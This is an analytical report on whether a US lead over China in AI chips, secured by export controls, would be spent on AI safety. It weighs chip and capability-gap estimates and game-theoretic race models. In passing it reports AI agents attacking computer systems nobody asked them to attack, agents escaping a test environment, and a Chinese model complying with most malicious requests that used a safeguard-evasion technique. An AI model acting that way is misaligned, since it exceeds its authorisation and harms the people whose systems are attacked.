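# Would a compute lead over rival states be spent on AI safety?

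## The argument that a chip lead buys time for safety

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. One argument for this policy is that if Chinese developers are far enough behind, American developers can slow down and make their systems safe without losing their lead.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave a numerical version of the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Schneider (2025), the interviewer, published it on February 5, 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to American ones in some respects. Schneider asked how Amodei, who had warned for years about an AI race, had come to favor export controls. Amodei saw no contradiction. He argued that if the United States is two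 years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months of that lead making sure that what it builds is safe, and still be in front. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can spare that time, because each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going.

Amodei went on to say that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. The more it relies on acceleration, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls widen the gap by slowing the adversary, without changing the leader's own pace. He expected to need some of both, and he thought a gap of more than about two years was unachievable.

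### Compute, developers, alignment and controls

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, most of it on specialized chips in large data centers. It matters because models get steadily better across a wide range of tasks as developers put more compute into training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei illustrated this with round numbers in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Talent, data and methods matter too, but governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable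 factor that could let China close the gap.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. At the time of the interview, Amodei counted three to five in the United States and one in China. Part of their safety work is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent alignment failure in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Developers also build safeguards against misuse, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and try to keep thieves from copying their models.

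Chip export controls are the American and allied rules on which of these chips, and which machines for making them, China may buy. The first version set a limit combining a chip's computing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, then sold China the H800, which had slower connections, until the US government banned that too in October 2023. The weaker H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay, and he wanted it banned too. The rules on chipmaking equipment matter for longer, because a country that has the machines can keep producing chips. According to Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*, US export law then covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

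### Five premises

Amodei's two years and six months depend on a chain of five premises. Any of them could be true and the next one false.

1. Export controls produce a compute lead: the United States and its allies have more or better AI chips than China.
2. The compute lead becomes a capability lead: the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some number of months.
3. Someone on the leading side is free to give up part of that margin.
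4. Whoever is free to give it up chooses to do so.
5. The time makes AI systems safer.

Whether export controls produce a compute lead depends largely on enforcement. Amodei conceded in the January essay that smugglers could bring tens of thousands of chips into China. He doubted they could bring in millions, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $100 billion.

A rough calculation shows how large a compute advantage is needed for a given lead in time. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's resources could train the leader's current model one year later, and a developer with a sixteenth could train it two years later. A two-year lead would therefore require roughly a sixteenfold advantage, assuming that the follower has the same methods and that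 its resources stay constant. Those resources usually grow, which shortens the lead.

Copying shortens the American lead further. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, which engineers call distillation. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, calls the lead "functionally illusory" if other states can distill American models, copy the algorithms behind them or steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Researchers can test this part of the argument by counting each side's chips and comparing American and Chinese models.

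A developer's freedom to slow down depends on its domestic rivals as much as on China. Its usable lead is the time it can lose before its nearest rival catches up. Chip controls don't widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two were three months apart, neither could give up six months alone without falling behind the other, however far back DeepSeek was.

Amodei answers that Western companies are subject to the same laws. A legislature can impose the same precautions on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and each company then knows that its competitors must take them too. No such authority governs both the United States and China. Opponents of American safety bills have argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". The argument would no longer hold if the United States had a lead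 over China.

It would also move the decision from companies to governments. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht argues that the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination among competitors and write the industry's consensus into law, because if one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains as before. In September 2026 he saw no interest from President Trump and little chance that Congress would act in time. The evidence on freedom to slow down therefore includes the gap between American companies, which formal models of races also include, and the US government's record.

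Whether the leader would be willing to slow down is a separate question. Amodei observes in his January essay, while making a different point, that when developers find a way to train the same model for half the money, they spend the savings on training a smarter one, because a smarter model is so valuable. Developers might treat spare time differently from spare money, particularly if the danger were plain to everyone involved. But the chip argument requires a leader to use its slack for safety rather than for more capability, which is the opposite of the habit Amodei describes. Mathematical models of races, experiments, war games, companies' past behavior and safety budgets, and the US government's use of its earlier leads also bear on whether a leader would choose to slow down.

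The argument also requires that the extra time be useful for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because nobody could say how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks that if developers used an extra year or two for alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

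A year or two is two to four times the six months of the interview. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In May, Anthropic had put that lead at "at least several months". At the low end of that range, the lead would not cover the time Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or an agreement with Beijing. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, moves to common limits among developers in democracies, and ends by seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. The evidence on whether the time would help comes from researchers' estimates of what safety work can achieve in a given number of months.

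### The claim about a neck-and-neck race

Anthropic's *2028* paper also argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones, or close behind, private developers in both countries are likely to feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent testing. It adds that governments could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly to avoid such a race.

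The part of the claim about governments fits what Amodei said of American safety bills, whose opponents already invoke China. The paper offers less support for the part about companies. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but not that American labs take fewer when Chinese labs are close behind.

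A comfortable lead would not necessarily make developers cautious, even if a close race does discourage caution. A company far ahead of China may still be racing its American competitors, or it may simply want a longer lead. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, the advantage deters aggression, and democracies have "critical breathing room" in which to set rules and norms for AI. Those rules might well include safety rules, but no developer in the scenario holds back a model, and nobody gives up any of the lead.

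### Two other arguments for the same controls

A politician or executive who supports chip controls may have no intention of slowing down, because other arguments lead to the same policy.

One argument for a chip lead is that democracies should lead in AI whatever they do about safety. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the incoming administration that it could establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, published later the same month, argues that if China gets millions of chips, both countries will have very powerful AI, and China may pull ahead by turning more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China doesn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while,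 and because AI can help build better AI, their temporary lead might become lasting. The essay contains no promise to slow down. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

On this view, slowing down for a month for safety loses a month, and possibly more if today's models speed up the building of later ones. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, uses this reasoning to argue against slowing down. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who says that the United States "cannot slow down" because a country that falls behind a self-improving rival may never catch up. Amodei instead gives AI's growing role in building its successors as his first reason for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities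 so that safety work can keep up.

The other argument is that the lead gives the United States bargaining power. Its supporters reason that China will join a mutual slowdown only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so a government that equalizes access to chips beforehand gives up its best leverage. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he hoped the United States could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that even from a position of strength, the United States could not get China to sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to use a threat, which it calls throttling, to bring about a mutual deal.

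Critics reply that a deal takes trust as well as leverage, and that the government that imposed the controls was not offering to lift them in exchange for a joint slowdown. The Chinese response to Amodei's September 2026 essay gives them some support. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American drive for technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed while asking for measures to slow China down. Bauschard worries that China might do worse than refuse a deal. If the American lead became overwhelming, Chinese leaders could conclude that they had little time left to act, and might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort. Singer is more hopeful, and thinks Beijing's position may change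 as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Bargaining and safety work also draw on the same lead. If developers use half of it for testing, their government has only half left to bargain with. If the government keeps all of it in reserve for a treaty, developers don't slow down for safety work in the meantime.

### Amodei's doubts and Anthropic's interest

Amodei offered the plan with little confidence. "It may be futile, it may not work out," he told ChinaTalk, and he conceded that a country would find it hard to have both a lead and enough caution.

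Amodei also has a commercial interest in chip controls. Anthropic sells access to its models, and the controls hold back some of its competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan cites, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of the slowdown Amodei proposed, since a slowdown that applies to everyone would suit the leading company, and Anthropic was then winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

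There is evidence on the other side. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company, wherever it is located, whose majority owners are headquartered in restricted regions such as China, and that no other frontier developer had done so. That turned away paying customers, though it presumably also made distillation harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account. Other companies also have a commercial interest in chip controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* notes that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with Microsoft and with Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips.

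A commercial motive does not make any of the five premises false. But it is a reason to compare Amodei's support for chip controls with his support for a slowdown, because the controls burden Anthropic's rivals, while a slowdown would also burden Anthropic. In early 2025 he firmly supported the controls, specifying the model number of the next chip to ban, but said "maybe" to a slowdown. By November 2026 he wanted both, with legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and no loosening of the controls.

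### What counts as spending a lead on safety

The three arguments recommend the same controls, so their supporters are hard to tell apart until a lead exists and someone has to decide how to use it. A developer or government spends a lead on safety when it gives up time, resources or freedom of action that it could have used to advance capabilities, in order to make AI systems safer. It may delay the training or release of a model, as Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would. It may also move staff and compute from capability research to safety research, pay for security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, or accept binding rules.

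Amodei proposed such rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. A company that campaigns for such a law spends none of its lead until the law is in force and a model has to wait for its test.

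Pacing is harder to classify, since people mean different things by it. Amodei means that companies keep training their models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In Parrack's more measurable version, developers keep serving customers but run their research below full speed, for example by capping the compute they use for it. He argues that with a large enough advantage in chips, the United States could set its research spending at twice China's and put the rest into safety and security. It would then be spending compute on safety and might lose no time. If the companies instead used the spare chips to serve more customers, they would have slowed their research without spending anything on safety. Leicht observed that, as of September 2026, the industry had not agreed whether a pacing standard should refer to capabilities, compute allocation,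 or the balance between current and new models.

Staying ahead does not in itself count as using the lead for safety, even for someone who believes that AI is safer in American hands. Delays for commercial or technical reasons do not count either, and some cases fall in between. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A pause after AI agents have escaped from a test environment is a safety measure, but a company that has to stop and repair a fault is not necessarily using its lead over China. A precaution that a developer would have taken even if China had been level is not evidence for the argument, because the developer did not need the lead to take it.

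## How large the lead is and who can afford to lose time

The size of the American lead depends first on which chips Chinese companies can get, and the US government has changed its policy on that several times.

### The chip controls since 2022

The October 2022 rules barred China from buying AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the aim was to make it hard for Chinese developers to gather the enormous numbers of chips that large-scale AI requires. Sales of Nvidia's H800 undercut that aim for a year. After the second round of rules, in October 2023, the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, a degraded version of Nvidia's H200.

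Over the same period, the United States worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. These measures limit the number and quality of the chips China makes for itself.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with new controls on some model weights. It would have given the US government a say over the third-country data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. But after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting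 GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore did little for the US lead, and Chinese companies could keep renting computing power abroad for another eighteen months.

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. On December 8, 2025, it approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* explains that rules issued the next month let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

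This would have cut the lead substantially if China had bought the chips, but it didn't, at least at first. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the Senate in April that China had bought none. Lohn attributes this to a Chinese policy of favoring domestic suppliers even when that causes shortages. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a ploy to get something better.

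The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers rented chips. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation, and the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90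 days to obtain a license, so any effect on Chinese models will come in 2027 at the earliest, and its size will depend on how many licenses the bureau grants.

### The gap in computing power

McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the processing performance of each chip. He assumes, in Huawei's favor, that it will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his central case, and that Nvidia's output will grow more slowly than it did in 2025. On his central assumptions, Huawei will produce under 3 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

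Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has since made its own estimate for 2026, with nearly the same result. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so these totals are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, and no more than 6 percent even at the edges of Epoch's uncertainty range. Huawei's output is limited by its supply of memory. Much of its recent production relied on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

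Both estimates compare a year's production at two companies, not the computing power available in two countries. Chinese companies received about 2.2 million Nvidia chips in 2025, compared with about 812,000 from Huawei, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Nvidia sells worldwide, and American developers also use chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

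Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States as a whole would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips.

Some advocates have given larger figures. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designers produced far more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude". The claim about capability fits the other estimates, but the claim about quantity is hard to reconcile with them. The lowest official figure for Chinese production in 2025 was 200,000 chips, and Nvidia's 4.5 million is about 22 times that. For the American total to be 100 times China's, other American designers would have had to supply about 15 million more.

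Spending plans suggest that the gap will keep growing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned about $53 billion over three years.

### The gap in months

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. By the main independent measures, they didn't. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into an index, and only American models have topped it since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

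The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, placing the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. It also did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's report suggested.

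These sources disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI finds that it is. But Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, which is at the bottom of Epoch's historical range. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have taken the lead among open models, so this lag roughly measures China's.

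Tests from the summer of 2026 suggest a wider gap in at least one dangerous skill, hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so on about 20. The evaluators did not estimate how many months of lead these results represent, and part of the comparison relied on a single benchmark.

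Converting scores into a lag in months introduces error, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways of handling this. If a Chinese model comes out in October and scores between American models from January and April, matching it to the January model gives a lag of nine months, and matching it to the April model gives six. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and measure the distance between the curves.

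Amodei gives a similar figure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November 2026 in which he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months apart from each other.

### Why so much compute yields so few months

If compute were all that mattered, the lead would be much longer than the measured seven or eight months. Amodei guessed that training costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival with an eleventh of the leader's compute should be about 21 months behind, and a rival with 4 percent of it about 28 months behind. A lag of seven or eight months would correspond to the leader having only about two and a half times the rival's compute.

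Chinese developers have more computing power than Chinese factories supply because they also use imported chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. City Journal cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smuggling provided about 10 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and perhaps as much as 40 percent. Anthropic describes a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Huawei also illicitly obtained nearly three million chip components in 2023 and 2024 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips.

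Each American developer also has only part of the American total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests that a fivefold national advantage may give a lead of only three to six months, because American chips are split among many companies. If five companies shared an elevenfold advantage equally, each would have about twice as much compute as the whole Chinese AI sector. This comparison overstates China's position, because China also has several competing developers, but it could become accurate if the Chinese government pooled the country's chips in one project. Much of the American advantage, meanwhile, would go into five parallel attempts to build roughly the same thing.

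A follower can also make up for having less compute by copying the leader's work. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, which lets them copy the results of experiments that American companies paid for. Alphabet and OpenAI have also accused Chinese companies of distillation. Anthropic points out that finding a better training method takes a great deal of compute, since researchers have to run many experiments, but once somebody publishes the method, a rival can adopt it by doing little more than reading the paper.

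McGuire, who strongly favors the controls, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithmic innovation and electricity generation, which leaves computing hardware as the one large American advantage. Lohn adds that Beijing has tempted and coerced researchers into moving to China, and that American policies have driven foreign talent away.

Stealing a model's weights is potentially the most damaging way for a rival to catch up, since it could wipe out a lead of any size in a day. Lohn argues that China has recently gained more reason to steal them, because the best models now give a real advantage in cyberattacks.

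Chip controls can reduce smuggling and, since November, renting. They do nothing about talent or published research, and they affect distillation only indirectly, because training on copied answers also takes some compute. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum. Anthropic believes that shutting off both illicit compute and illicit access to models could produce its hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months. The 21 months calculated above is within that range, but the calculation assumes that copying stops.

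The measured lag may also reflect Chinese companies' goals. In Lohn's account, American companies race to build the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies try to get cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible. If Beijing decided that frontier models mattered more, it could concentrate its existing chips on them, and the lag might shrink.

### What one company can lose, and what all of them can

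Suppose the best Chinese developer trails the leading American company by nine months, and the nearest American rival trails it by two months. Nine months is slightly more than Epoch and CAISI measure and is in the middle of Amodei's range. Two months fits his remark about American companies.

If the leading company stops work on its own, its American rival catches up after two months and a Chinese company after nine, so its usable lead is the smaller gap of two months. If a law or an agreement stops all the American companies together, none of them gains on the others, and they can lose up to nine months before China catches up.

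| Gap to China | Gap to nearest US rival | One company acting alone can lose | All US companies together can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 2 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | none | none | 9 months |

If chip controls doubled the lead over China, the last column would grow by nine months and the column before it would not change. The controls would help a company acting alone only if its closest competitor were Chinese, which has not been the case at any point since Epoch's record began in 2023.

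A company could accept second place and stop for longer than two months, and it would still be ahead of China. But its American rival would then reach the next level of capability first. If that level is dangerous, the delay would have done nothing to make the first dangerous model safer.

Developers can use up the nine-month lead only once, unless it grows back. They don't have to stop work to use it. If all the American companies worked at half speed while China kept its pace, the lead would last 18 months, at the end of which the two sides would be level. Few governments would let the lead disappear. If Washington wanted to keep a three-month lead, six months would remain for safety, or a year at half speed.

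The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers stay close mainly by copying, that assumption is too pessimistic, because an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. They might close the first few months of the gap quickly, then slow down as they ran out of newer American models to learn from. The lead would then last longer than calculated. Nobody can say how much longer without knowing how much of China's progress comes from copying, and the American companies that complain about distillation have an interest in a high estimate.

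The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was at least six weeks. If it had set the company back a full six weeks, it would have used up about two thirds of a two-month lead over a domestic rival but less than a sixth of a nine-month lead over China. Even nine months may be too little time for the safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

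### When each month covers more progress

These are calendar months, and the amount of progress in a month has increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At the new rate, a seven-month lead covers about as much progress as 13 months did before. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

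Suppose the leader's newest models double the speed of its research, and a follower nine months behind gets the same speedup only when it has built equally good models. For nine months the leader moves at twice the old speed while the follower moves at the old speed. After that, both move at the new speed. The follower is still nine months behind, but the capability gap has doubled, from nine to 18 months of progress at the old speed.

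In this example the usable lead hasn't changed, but a leader who stops for three months now gives up what used to be six months of progress. A leader who values the lead for military or commercial reasons will be less willing to do that, and so will an American company that is two months ahead of another. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* draws the opposite lesson, arguing that every month of lead matters for safety in such a period because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. Both effects can be real, because faster progress makes a month of delay more useful to those who want time to check their systems and a bigger loss to those who want to stay ahead.

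The lag may not stay at nine months. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound, because a developer with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers, do more experiments and find better methods. Chip controls would then add more to the lead over China than they do today. But Anthropic also says that Chinese developers use American models in their own research. As long as they can do so, they get some of the same speedup without building those models themselves.

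### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch and CAISI can compare only the models they can test, and CAISI's eight-month figure covers only publicly released ones. A company's best model may be unreleased. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners but did not release it to the public. Lohn told the commission that China could not try the model and would have to steal it to learn its capabilities.

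If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the measured one. For example, if the measured lead were eight months, and American models were released three months after they were finished while Chinese models were released immediately, the true lead would be 11 months. Withholding a model may also lengthen the lead, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't use.

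Estimates can also overstate the lead. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and a developer or military program that released nothing would not appear in any index. American officials might then believe they had nine months when they had five. Leads over domestic rivals are no easier to measure, since a company that is two months ahead by release dates may be level with a competitor, or behind it, in models still being tested. A leader that used up its whole estimated lead would fall behind if the estimate was too high. The shortest gap in Epoch's record is four months, less than half of the nine in the example.

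## What mathematical models of technology races predict about a leader

The size of a lead does not determine how its holder uses it. Economists and political scientists have studied that choice with game theory, in which each player does whatever serves it best given what it expects the others to do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In an early and influential model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, but in a model from September 2026, it can make the leader race. These predictions differ mostly because the models give the leader different alternatives to spending its lead on safety.

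### A race for a fixed prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

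Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus enmity, where enmity is how much worse a rival's win is for the team than its own. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by setting its own safety level just below 0.9. The follower would get almost 0.9 from winning this way and only 0.5 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level until the follower would no longer benefit from overtaking.

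The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level just below *s* minus the lead, and that is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no greater than the lead divided by enmity. The leader wants the highest safety level that keeps the follower behind, and no safety level can exceed 1:

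leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues reach. At enmity 0.5 it gives the following results.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | none |

A lead of 1 equals the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If complete precautions took 18 months, the midpoint of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, a nine-month lead would be a lead of 0.5. At enmity 0.5, the leader would spend the full 18 months on precautions. It can spend longer than its lead because the follower also spends nine months on them. At enmity 1, the follower takes no precautions, and the leader spends nine months on them, exactly its lead. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead therefore corresponds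 to the case of maximum enmity.

The leader spends its whole lead on safety because, under the model's assumptions, it has no other use for it. In the model, success is worth 1 whether the team wins by a day or by ten years. The leader also cannot sell better AI models along the way or use its current lead to build a longer one.

### Ding's objection

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages responsible development. He writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes, and cites Armstrong and colleagues in support.

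The passage he quotes describes the effect of adding teams when each team knows only its own capability. In that version of the model, extra teams make the race more dangerous if capability matters little and safer if it matters a lot. At enmity 0.5, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to just over 1 percent. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks when they don't know their rivals' capabilities, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

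None of this concerns the size of a lead. When the teams do know each other's capabilities, a leader in the model is always at least as safe with a bigger lead as with a smaller one, which contradicts Ding on this point. Extra teams always add danger in that version too.

The model does have better support for his doubt. When teams know only their own capabilities, and enmity is again 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6 whether its one rival is at 0.8 or at 0.1. The team cannot see how large its lead is, so a larger lead does not make it more careful. This matters if the best Chinese models are secret.

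Ding also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on AI safety. In the model, that would raise enmity, and the safety level is the lead divided by enmity. Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.2 at enmity 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 0.75, the safety level would fall to 0.4. Nobody has measured how much the controls raise enmity, so this is only a possibility, but one plausible exception is enough to support Ding's claim that a large lead is not *necessarily* safer.

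### When being further ahead pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the fixed prize with profits that two firms earn continuously. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

Safety research advances at its own steady speed, more slowly than a racing firm does. This research sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

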